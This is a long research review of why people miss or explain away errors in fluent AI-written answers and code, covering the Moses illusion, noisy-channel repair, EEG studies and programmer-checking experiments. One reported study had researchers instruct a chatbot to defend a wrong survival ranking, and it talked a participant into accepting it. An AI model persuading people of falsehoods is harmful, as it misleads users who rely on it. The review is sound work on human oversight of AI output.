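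The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so different raters could explain some of the difference. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of wording itself, because an argument gives the reader new considerations, such as the possible trampoline, and Palta and colleagues did not compare well-written arguments with clumsy ones.

Oliveira and colleagues claim more broadly that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Their evidence comes from three rounds in which three evaluators assessed four chatbots' answers to 10, 7 and 6 prompts. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then reviewed the evaluators' comments. In the second round, Gemini's answer to a question about bus passengers' rights was 1,551 words long, while another chatbot's was 386. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references,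 even when the references were weak or irrelevant.

The third round included questions about things that did not exist. When asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes in the field. None of the evaluators objected, even though they were academics who worked with generative AI and knew the purpose of the study.

The study's design can't show that fluency was the reason. All the answers were fluent, so there were no less fluent ones to compare them with, and the longer ones also contained more information and more references. The evaluators and analysts all belonged to the research team, and they reported an overwhelming workload. The evaluators also disagreed. For an answer about travelling to a meeting, one gave the lowest possible score for relevance, another gave a middling score and the third gave the highest.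 The study is a good source of hypotheses about what impresses readers, but it can't establish how often fluent wording hides an error.

Oliveira and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people put more trust in answers that expressed certainty and in longer answers, even when the longer answers were less accurate. The result for certainty differs from that of Park and colleagues, who found no effect of tone on trust. Participants in the Park study each saw a single moral judgment and could rely on their own sense of right and wrong, so tone may have influenced them less.

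### Hard-to-read fonts

If easy reading hides errors, making text harder to read should expose them. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency", and it depends on more than smooth wording. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists print fonts, handwriting, colour contrast, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the things that affect it.

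In theory, people examine easy text less closely because they take ease as a sign of familiarity and familiarity as a sign of truth. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) cites an experiment in which people more often accepted a saying as true when it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when the same idea was worded without a rhyme ("woes unite enemies").

Song and Schwarz tested the theory by giving students one misleading question and one sound one, in either plain black Arial or a grey script font. The misleading question was how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah) in the first experiment, and what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah) in the second. They told students to answer "can't say" to any such question. The sound question was which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

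| Response | Experiment 1, easy font | Experiment 1, hard font | Experiment 2, easy font | Experiment 2, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading question: fell for it | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Misleading question: "can't say" | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Sound question: "Switzerland" | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Students fell for the misleading question less often in the hard font, but in the first experiment they also did much worse on the question that wasn't misleading. Across both questions, they answered correctly 47% of the time in either font in the first experiment, and 43% of the time in the easy font and 45% in the hard font in the second. Song and Schwarz concluded that the hard font made students less likely to rely on the first answer that came to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong but hurts when it is right.

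This is not quite the same as raising more false alarms, because no student called the sound question misleading. Those who got it wrong either wrote "don't know" or named another country. The samples were tiny. In the second experiment, neither the increase in "can't say" answers nor the drop in correct answers to the sound question was statistically significant, although both patterns held when Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments.

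The underlying theory has done poorly in tests. In an experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, students answered short maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong. About 90% made at least one mistake when the font was normal, but only 35% did when it was barely legible. Meyer, Thompson, Schuldt and colleagues (2015) pooled the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at people of different cognitive ability, different settings and different formats. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they made people think more analytically.

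Research on the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or losses, has produced mixed results. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, report this effect of the font but found no reliable effect across four other tests of framing. Researchers have also had great difficulty replicating the claim that students learn more from text in a hard-to-read font.

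These failures undermine the explanation that difficult print makes people think harder, but they don't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because noticing a false name in a question is a different task from solving a maths problem. A Harvard Business Review article nonetheless recommended harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools to help users find errors, which Collins (2025) criticises in *The study that just won't die*. Even if such a font made users warier, the original experiments suggest that users might also doubt words that the tool had transcribed correctly.

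### General belief or sensitivity?

On this evidence, fluent and confident wording probably makes people more likely to believe answers in general, but there is no clear proof that it makes wrong answers harder to tell from right ones. The best evidence of such a loss of sensitivity comes from the arguments in Palta and colleagues' experiment, which changed the content as well as the tone. The entire effect of a confident tone could be a shift in the criterion, meaning that people become more willing to accept answers whether they are right or wrong.

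Fluency can still lower sensitivity across a whole set of answers, even if it raises belief in each answer by the same amount. Suppose a system words its right answers smoothly and many of its wrong ones clumsily. Readers who distrust clumsy wording will reject some of the wrong answers without knowing anything about the subject. If a new version words everything smoothly, those readers lose this clue. They will believe more of the wrong answers and no more of the right ones, even though they judge wording the same way as before.

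## When an error gets through, was it unnoticed or explained away?

Readers who believe a smoothly worded wrong answer may never have noticed the error, or they may have noticed something odd and explained it away. Psychologists began trying to separate these possibilities long before chatbots existed. They asked questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ...", which also appeared in the font experiments. Most people answer "two" even if they know the Ark was Noah's, a mistake called the Moses illusion.

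### The Moses illusion

As Speckmann and Unkelbach recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, then asked four that each contained a wrong term. People who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of these questions as if nothing were wrong.

Erickson and Mattson also varied the wrong name, replacing Noah with Moses, Adam, Abraham or Nixon. People fell for the question more often when the name was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon, which is a blatant error where Moses is a near miss. This comparison is better controlled than the one between the violet and neon-green suns, because only one word changes and the tone stays the same.

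The illusion was weaker, at 26.5%, when people judged whether a statement beginning with Moses was true. This version changed both the task and the position of the name, so either could be the reason. But a question about the number of animals mentions Moses only in passing, as chatbots mention many things. Someone who asks about the colour of the sun will probably pay more attention to the word "violet" than to a wrong date in the same paragraph.

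People might play along with a flawed question out of politeness, because they assume that anyone who asks a question expects an answer. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave people four options for every question, including "can't say". In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them flawed. They gave the expected answer to 49% of the flawed questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the flawed questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

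Ignorance and laziness don't explain much of the illusion either. In a second experiment, with 200 people online, Speckmann and Unkelbach checked afterwards whether each person knew the correct terms. Leaving out the questions whose correct terms people didn't know reduced the illusion only from 54% to 52%. In a third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They fell for an average of 8.05 of the 20 flawed questions, compared with 9.58 for students with no money at stake. They did not give significantly more correct answers overall.

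Some of the people who accepted near-miss errors in ChatGPT's answers may therefore have known the right answer all along.

### Partial matching

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, consider four explanations, drawing mainly on earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit.

One explanation is that people notice the wrong name but overlook it to be cooperative, which would be a kind of silent repair. Reder and Kusbit asked some people to answer "can't say" to flawed questions and others to ignore small flaws and answer the intended question. If people normally noticed the flaw and chose to overlook it, reporting it should have been the easier task. But the people who had to ignore flaws were faster and made fewer mistakes.

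People who miss the wrong name aren't simply skipping over it. When Reder and Kusbit measured how long people spent on each word, those who missed the error had spent at least as long on the wrong name as those who caught it, and perhaps longer. Some of them may still have briefly sensed that something was off about the name and read on.

When people studied the facts shortly beforehand, they answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they did not catch more of the errors. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people miss errors because they fail to retrieve the right fact from memory.

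That leaves partial matching, the explanation that Kamas and colleagues favour, in which a reader compares the words of a question with what they remember but stops once enough of them match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a well-known story about water, so readers often accept Moses in Noah's place, but not Nixon. Some tolerance is useful, because people rarely word a question exactly the way someone else learned the answer. But it also means that a near-miss error can pass the same check as a correct statement.

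Expertise does reduce the illusion, according to research by Cantor and Marsh that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite. Partial matching may explain why expertise helps when merely knowing the right name makes so little difference. Someone who knows the Bible well remembers many things that are true of Noah but not of Moses, so the two match less closely.

In several earlier experiments, people rejected Moses more often when the sentence emphasised his name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind". Kamas and colleagues tested whether emphasis makes people better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. Twenty-seven students studied true sentences with the correct name in capitals ("NOAH"), the answer in capitals ("TWO") or no capitals, and then answered questions.

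| Capitals in the study sentence | Flawed questions answered as if sound | Sound questions answered "can't say" | Sensitivity (A′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 24% | 4% | 0.896 |
| Answer | 33% | 3% | 0.865 |
| None | 29% | 3% | 0.888 |

The students who had studied the name in capitals did not clearly become better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Sensitivity, measured by A′ (0.5 for guesswork, 1 for perfect discrimination), did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Kamas and colleagues therefore conclude that the capitals had changed the students' criterion, but the evidence for this is weak, since the difference in criterion was not statistically significant either.

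### The noisy-channel model

Partial matching explains how someone can answer the intended question without noticing the wrong word. Another theory holds that readers correct what they read. It treats communication as a noisy channel, in which a writer may slip or a listener may mishear, so the words that arrive can differ from the ones intended. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) developed an influential version of it. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the central formula, which in words is:

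P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended becomes read)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the one on the page. On the right, P(intended) is how likely a writer is to mean that sentence in the first place, and P(intended becomes read) is how likely it is to turn into the one on the page. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The actual probability of each possible sentence is its product divided by the sum of the products for all possible sentences.

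The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. But a writer who meant that the daughter received the candle could have produced it by leaving out "to". Suppose the plausible meaning has a probability of 0.1, the literal meaning 0.0001, and such a slip 0.01. The product for the plausible meaning is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The literal meaning requires no slip, so its product is about 0.0001. The reader should therefore repair the sentence with a probability of 0.001 ÷ 0.0011, or about 91%.

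If the repair required two slips, their combined probability would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The product for the plausible meaning would fall to 0.00001, and the probability of repair would fall to about 9%. The model predicts that readers are more likely to repair an error when fewer slips separate it from the plausible wording. The table adds two more cases, also with invented figures.

| Invented case | Product for the plausible meaning | Product for the literal meaning | Probability of repair |
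|---|---|---|---|
| One slip | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 91% |
| Two slips | 0.1 × 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 9% |
| One slip by a careful writer | 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| One slip, believable literal meaning | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.05 | 2% |

Readers often make this repair. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* cites four studies in which people took the candle sentence to mean that the daughter received the candle. Readers are less likely to repair "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the writer would have to have added a word by mistake instead of dropping one. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, found the same difference in an early version of ChatGPT.

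According to *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Gibson and colleagues' model also predicts that people will make more repairs when communication is noisier, and fewer when the speaker is more likely to say strange things. The last two rows of the table follow the same logic and suggest that readers will seldom repair a chatbot's errors in this way. Chatbots rarely drop words or make typos, so readers have little reason to suspect a slip. More importantly, a near-miss error is often believable as it stands. Someone who half remembers that Napoleon was short has no reason to repair a claim that he was 5 feet 4 inches tall, and a reader unfamiliar with a drug would not repair a dose that has lost its decimal point.

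The model therefore predicts that readers will mentally correct errors that are close to the truth in wording but absurd in meaning. A reader who knows the subject well may find a false claim absurd enough to correct, while a newcomer takes it literally and believes it.

Readers' sense of which slips are likely also comes from other people. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* reports that readers' corrections closely follow the mistakes that speakers and writers make. One of its examples is "The gift for the children are under the bed", in which the nearby plural "children" could have led the writer to put "are" instead of "is". A chatbot that gives the wrong height for Napoleon has not made this kind of slip, and it may never have been about to write the correct height.

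A noisy-channel repair can be unconscious. In the mishearing study, listeners in background noise often reported hearing a word that suited the sentence instead of the similar-sounding word the researchers played. Charitable reinterpretation, by contrast, starts with noticing that something doesn't fit. A reader who automatically corrects a wrong word ends up with the same correct belief as someone who corrects it knowingly, but has no doubt to report. Researchers disagree about when repairs happen. Some think people misinterpret the candle sentence as they read it, while others think people understand it correctly and go wrong only when they answer a question about it.

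### Recordings of brain activity

People can't report a repair they are unaware of, so researchers have looked for traces of it in electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. They average the signal over many words of the same kind to find the typical response to that kind. One part of the response, the N400, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for words that don't fit the meaning of the sentence. Another part, the P600, is a positive wave at around 600 milliseconds that is larger after grammatical errors and some other words that may require a second look.

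*Decomposition of surprisal* (Li and Futrell, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which Ryskin and colleagues compared different endings to sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…".

| Ending | Type of ending | N400 compared with "anecdote" | P600 compared with "anecdote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | Correct | | |
| hearse | Wrong meaning | Larger | No clear difference |
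| anecdotes | Wrong grammar | No clear difference | Larger |
| antidote | Wrong meaning, but close in form to the right word | Larger, but less so than for "hearse" | Larger, but less so than for "anecdotes" |

"Antidote" makes as little sense here as "hearse", but readers can easily tell which word was intended. The smaller N400 suggests they partly treated it as "anecdote", and the P600 suggests they then registered the mismatch with the word on the page.

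Li and Futrell turn this interpretation into a mathematical model. They start from a word's surprisal, which is −log P(word | context), so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. They divide it into two parts:

surprisal = shallow surprisal + deep surprisal

Shallow surprisal, which the model links to the N400, measures the work of forming a quick, approximate reading. Deep surprisal, which it links to the P600, measures the remaining work of getting from that reading to the exact word. If a reader first takes "antidote" for "anecdote", the shallow part is small and more of the surprisal is deep.

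The same trace may not appear when the wrong word resembles the right one only in meaning. Li and Futrell also discuss an experiment by Ito and colleagues (2016) with sentences about a student going to the library to borrow a book. When the last word was "hook" instead of "book", readers showed a reduced N400 and a P600, much as they did with "antidote". When it was "page", the N400 was also reduced, but there was no P600. Li and Futrell attribute the reduced N400 for "page" to the word's association with books rather than to a repair. Many of a chatbot's factual errors are more like "page" than "hook", because a wrong date or height is the right kind of answer but doesn't look like a misspelling.

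Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded people's responses to errors that an AI model had made by itself. They had the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe photographs, chose 60 descriptions that contained mistakes, and took one wrong sentence and one correct one from each. The wrong sentences misstated details such as which things were in the picture, how many there were or where they were. Each sentence was plausible on its own, so a reader could catch the error only by comparing the sentence with the picture.

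The 27 participants, aged 19 to 30, looked at each picture for six seconds. The picture then disappeared, and a sentence appeared one word at a time. Participants judged whether the sentence matched the picture and were right 84.29% of the time. Based on the accuracy Zhu and colleagues report for each type of error, they missed about 12% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 20% of the correct sentences.

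Wrong words that participants caught produced larger brain responses than correct words, from about 50 to 750 milliseconds after the word appeared. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between missed errors and correct words in any of 28 comparisons, which covered seven regions of the scalp during four periods.

This fits the idea that participants did not notice the errors they missed. If they had often noticed a mismatch and then repaired it, we might expect a weaker version of the response to "antidote", with some sign of conflict followed by a second look. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent errors do not trigger the processes people use to check facts.

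There are several reasons to be cautious. The percentages imply that each person missed only about seven errors, and an average over seven words is noisy. Zhu and colleagues calculate that their study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations or more, and conclude that there was no medium or large difference. But such a study would still miss a real difference of 0.46 standard deviations about one time in five, and would usually miss a smaller one. The researchers did not run an equivalence test, which would have directly tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore.

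When Zhu and colleagues compared missed errors with caught ones, the difference in the N400 period fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. They take this to mean that people may have registered a conflict without realising it, even when they accepted the sentence. But the missed errors did not differ significantly from the correct words in that period either. A weak response to missed errors, midway between the responses to caught errors and correct words, could produce both results.

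The researchers also trained computer models to classify words from the EEG signals. The models distinguished caught errors from correct words well, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. They could not distinguish missed errors from either correct words or caught errors. If missed errors looked like correct words in the EEG, the models should have been able to tell them from caught ones. The models probably had too few missed errors to learn from.

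The researchers had also told participants to judge whether each sentence matched its picture, which gave them little reason to read charitably. A large response to a caught error may partly reflect that participants were looking for mismatches. A participant could also have read "three dogs", remembered two, and decided at the end that their memory must be wrong. That would be accommodation, but it would happen after the researchers had measured the response to the wrong word.

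### Text that readers believe an AI wrote

Readers may respond differently to an odd sentence if they think an AI wrote it. In *Who Wrote the Story?* (Chládková, Svoboda and Filip, 2026), 38 Czech speakers read two fairy tales during EEG recording. The researchers told them that a person had written one story and an AI the other, although people had written both. A quarter of the sentences ended with a word that made no sense. In both stories, these words produced a larger N400 than sensible endings did, but the difference was smaller in the story labelled as AI-written.

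Chládková and colleagues conclude that readers predict upcoming words less strongly when they think the text comes from an AI. Under the noisy-channel model, readers might instead expect more nonsense from an AI and so find it less surprising. Weaker prediction might make readers less likely to notice a wrong word, whereas expecting nonsense might make them more likely to reject it. The participants read silently and did not judge the sentences, so the experiment can't show which of these happened. It also used blatant errors rather than subtle ones.

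An AI label may matter less for near-miss errors. *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM* notes that, according to earlier research on computers, people often don't adjust to dealing with a machine until something violates their expectations. A nonsensical word would violate them, but a plausible wrong date might not.

### Doubt that ends in acceptance

The Moses experiments are strong evidence that people can miss an error in a sentence even when they know the correct fact. They provide little evidence about people who do feel a doubt, because those people usually answer "can't say" and are counted as having caught the error. Evidence that people charitably explain errors away has to come from situations in which they can express a doubt and then talk themselves out of it.

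The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described an extreme case in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Ten students thought they were trying out a new form of counselling. Each asked a "counsellor" in another room a series of yes-or-no questions about a personal problem and commented on every answer. The experimenter had used random numbers to decide the answers in advance, but the students treated them as advice. When one answer contradicted another, they looked for a reason, such as the counsellor having learned more about the problem in the meantime.

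This is accommodation in a pure form, since the students supplied all the sense they found in the answers. But the experiment can't show how common such behaviour is with AI errors. It had few participants and no comparison with genuine advice, and the students believed they were talking to a person. They also couldn't have identified any answer as false, because the questions were about their personal lives and had no agreed right answers.

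Unlike Garfinkel's counsellor, a chatbot can also give reasons for its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot that 77 people worked with. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to rank 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and was instructed to defend it. For example, it might claim that matches were crucial on the moon because there was little oxygen, although they would not burn there.

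Liu and colleagues recorded mouse and keyboard activity and looked for patterns among people who relied heavily on the chatbot, meaning they ranked the items worse with its help than without it. In one pattern, nine people paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant wrote afterwards that they had discussed with the chatbot why they disagreed, "and it convinced me".

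That participant evidently noticed a conflict and resolved it in the AI's favour. The participants in this group also made some effort to check the ranking, so they did not accept it blindly. But they checked by questioning the chatbot that had produced the wrong ranking and had been instructed to argue for it. People who relied less on the chatbot often used it differently. One asked what conditions were like on the moon and how each item might be useful, then ranked the items without copying the chatbot's list.

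The logs don't show whether all nine participants had the same experience. A long pause could be hesitation, slow reading or a distraction, and the participants described their strategies only after the task. Liu and colleagues found the pattern only in the ranking task, where people had to judge the advice by common sense, and not when people summarised an article they could reread or planned a trip with details they could look up. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that they might be paid less if they did not take the experiment seriously. If the chatbot had changed its answer when challenged, more of them might have kept their original view.

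People can also misjudge evidence in front of them without anyone persuading them. Some programmers, for example, misread signs of a fault in AI-written code. And readers may repair an error without showing any doubt, for instance by filling in a missing step in an AI's reasoning.

Researchers would have to record doubt itself to find out how often it precedes acceptance, and few do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person may recognise that an airline chatbot's answer about refunds needs checking and still act on it, or may reject the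 answer without having found anything wrong with it.

The review contains no new data on how often people voice such doubts. All 18 studies it lists examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers therefore often infer a change in scepticism from a change in reliance. For example, someone who follows less of the AI's advice after seeing a warning may have become more doubtful, or may have had the same doubts before and become more willing to act on them.

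Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a reader might doubt an answer. The answer may seem implausible, contradict itself or conflict with what the reader knows, or the reader may know that AI systems often make mistakes with that kind of content, such as figures, citations or policy terms. A near-miss error gives less of the first kind of warning, so the second could be especially useful for catching it. But none of the studies in the review compared how closely people examine different kinds of content.

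## Do programmers find hidden faults in code written by an AI agent?

Checking code leaves a better record than checking prose, because a computer can log every test a programmer runs, while a reader may doubt a claim without showing it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used such logs in *Looks Fine to Me* to follow what people did with faulty code from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself once told what to build.

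The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". The main experiment therefore compared faults that visibly stop code from working with faults that don't. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, each completed six short tasks, such as adding up a member's charges. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which caused errors on certain inputs but not in the automatic checks participants had to run. In the remaining two it failed those checks. Participants could read, edit and test the code, ask the agent about it and reopen the task description. They knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

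The silent defects were near-miss errors, since the rest of the code was right. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%. Being suspicious of everything isn't enough to produce a high fix rate, as it is for a detection rate, because participants had to find a fault to fix it. But Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants mistakenly changed correct code.

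The visible failures were cruder than the silent defects (for example, a function that returned nothing), and they also came with a warning. When code failed the checks, a comment explained what was wrong, and participants could not hand in the code until it passed. The experiment therefore mainly compares faults that come with a warning and faults that don't, and it can't show how much the size of a fault matters. Participants would probably also have fixed a one-character slip if a failed check had flagged it.

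### A test that exposes the fault

In one task, the agent had to calculate what each member owed from approved charges, cancelled charges and refunds. Its code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them, when it should have subtracted them. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
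| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal it. Even a participant who tested cancelled charges would see the expected total.

Nine of 12 participants fixed this fault, the highest number for any task. The lowest was one of 12, for a task that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had used "<=" where "<" belonged, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became a single class. The low rate is more likely due to the code going wrong only when one class starts at the exact moment another ends than to the error being one character long. Rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

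Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking went in each of 71 cases. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 cases, examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in 40, produced evidence that could reveal the fault in 35, and recognised the fault in 30. The largest drop was the 25 cases in which participants did extra checks but did not examine a risk connected with the requirements.

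| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory ones | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after examining the relevant risk | 26 |
| Fixed the fault in another way | 2 |

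Most failures came from checks that didn't test for the fault, since only six participants ran no extra check. One participant ran the test cases and the compulsory check and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so they tested that and found the fault.

These logs also help separate errors people overlook from errors they explain away. In 34 of the 43 cases that ended without a fix, participants never produced any output that contradicted the code, so they had no test result to explain away. They could still have felt a doubt while reading the code and dismissed it. The five cases of misread evidence are more ambiguous because the logs don't record what participants thought. They may have looked at the odd result without registering it, like the students in Manzey and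 colleagues' experiment who opened the right readings but couldn't report them. They may also have noticed it and found a reason to accept it, which would be accommodation.

Programmers outside the laboratory seem to rely on similar general checks. Of the 116 people surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 73.3% validated AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, while 26.7% used unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Only 25.0% thoroughly read every line before running the code. All but one had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers reported this less often, but the survey data include only bugs that someone found, and people who read carefully may discover more of their own mistakes. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they had difficulty spotting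 problems in plausible-looking code from AI agents.

### More faults fixed, but no less confidence

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more, with the correct code, silent defect and visible failure in the same order. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

Participants made some extra check in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. But the share of cases in which they produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. Four of the five cases of misread evidence were in the first round. After allowing for differences between tasks, only the improvements in recognising and fixing faults were statistically significant.

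Seeing their results may have taught participants to choose their checks better. It may also have made them expect a trick. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". A programmer at work would have less reason to expect a trap. Practice with the agent could also have helped. No group did the second round without having seen its earlier results, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

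Participants were usually confident in their solutions even when they had missed a fault. They rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix. Their average confidence for tasks with silent defects barely changed after they saw their results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and anyone who has just found a fault has good reason to feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on faults they resolved (an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for those they didn't), but some of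 the extra time must have gone into making and testing the repair. When they succeeded, they spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Skill with Python seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and participants rated their own skill, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

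### The task after a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more alert to the next fault. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more attentive for a short time, and that a single success may be enough for their attention to lapse again.

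The second figure comes from only six people, most of whom contributed two cases. One more fix would have doubled their rate. Each participant kept the same order in both rounds, so the comparison is between different people, and the six may have been worse at finding faults regardless of order. The researchers' main test gives a p-value of 0.046, so a difference at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if order had no effect. Adjusting for task difficulty did not remove the difference, but with so few people it could not rule out differences in skill.

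Fading alertness also doesn't easily explain the low rate. If the effect of a visible failure wore off, people should perform as they would have without it. But participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39%, while the group with a correct task in between fixed 9%. Either the correct task made people unusually careless or chance played a large part. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one.

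### Programmers' verdicts on AI-written assertions

If people struggle to find the right test, an AI system could write the tests for them, but they would then need to know whether those tests were right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't.

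In one study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about its result. The functions were correct, and participants judged whether the assertions were too. The assertions came from earlier research with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. Unlike the silent defects, the wrong assertions were mistakes that a model had made by itself, though the researchers left out trivial and very long assertions.

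Participants gave the right verdict on 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about the same whether their verdicts were right or wrong, close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Programmers judged 73.9% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, mostly because they tended to accept assertions. Their sensitivity to the difference between correct and incorrect assertions (d′) was about 0.6. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards either answer, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly, so low sensitivity is a more serious weakness than the tendency to accept.

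Results for individual functions make the distinction clearer. For a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues picked three functions where people's success with the correct and wrong assertions differed most, and two where it differed least. The false alarms and d′ in the table are calculated from their percentages and are rough, because only about 14 people judged each assertion.

| Function | Wrong assertion judged wrong | Correct assertion judged wrong | d′ |
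|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| match_parens | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
| choose_num | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| any_int | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |

People could hardly tell the correct assertion from the wrong one for either "common" or "match_parens". They almost always accepted assertions about "common" and rejected those about "match_parens", which made their detection rate very low for the first and very high for the second.

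The function "common" takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The wrong assertion includes a condition that each item must occur exactly once, which looks like a safeguard against duplicates. But the condition counts occurrences in the result, which has one 1, instead of in the first list, which has two. The assertion therefore requires the result to be [1, 1] and raises an error although the function is right. A reader who sees a condition about duplicates may not work out which list it counts in.

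With "any_int", the wrong assertion left out the requirement that all the inputs be integers. Programmers could find this fault by comparing the assertion with the description one requirement at a time. Omissions were the hardest errors to catch in the moral explanations that Park and colleagues studied, where readers had no list of requirements to check against. An omission may be easy to notice if a written specification shows what should be there.

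The follow-up study also suggests why people so seldom produce evidence that reveals an error. Ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They called an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. People who never become suspicious may therefore never try the test that would expose the error. One programmer said "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct" and accepted the assertion, though Kaufman and colleagues don't say whether it was wrong. Of the 12 verdicts that drew on intuition, 7 were wrong.

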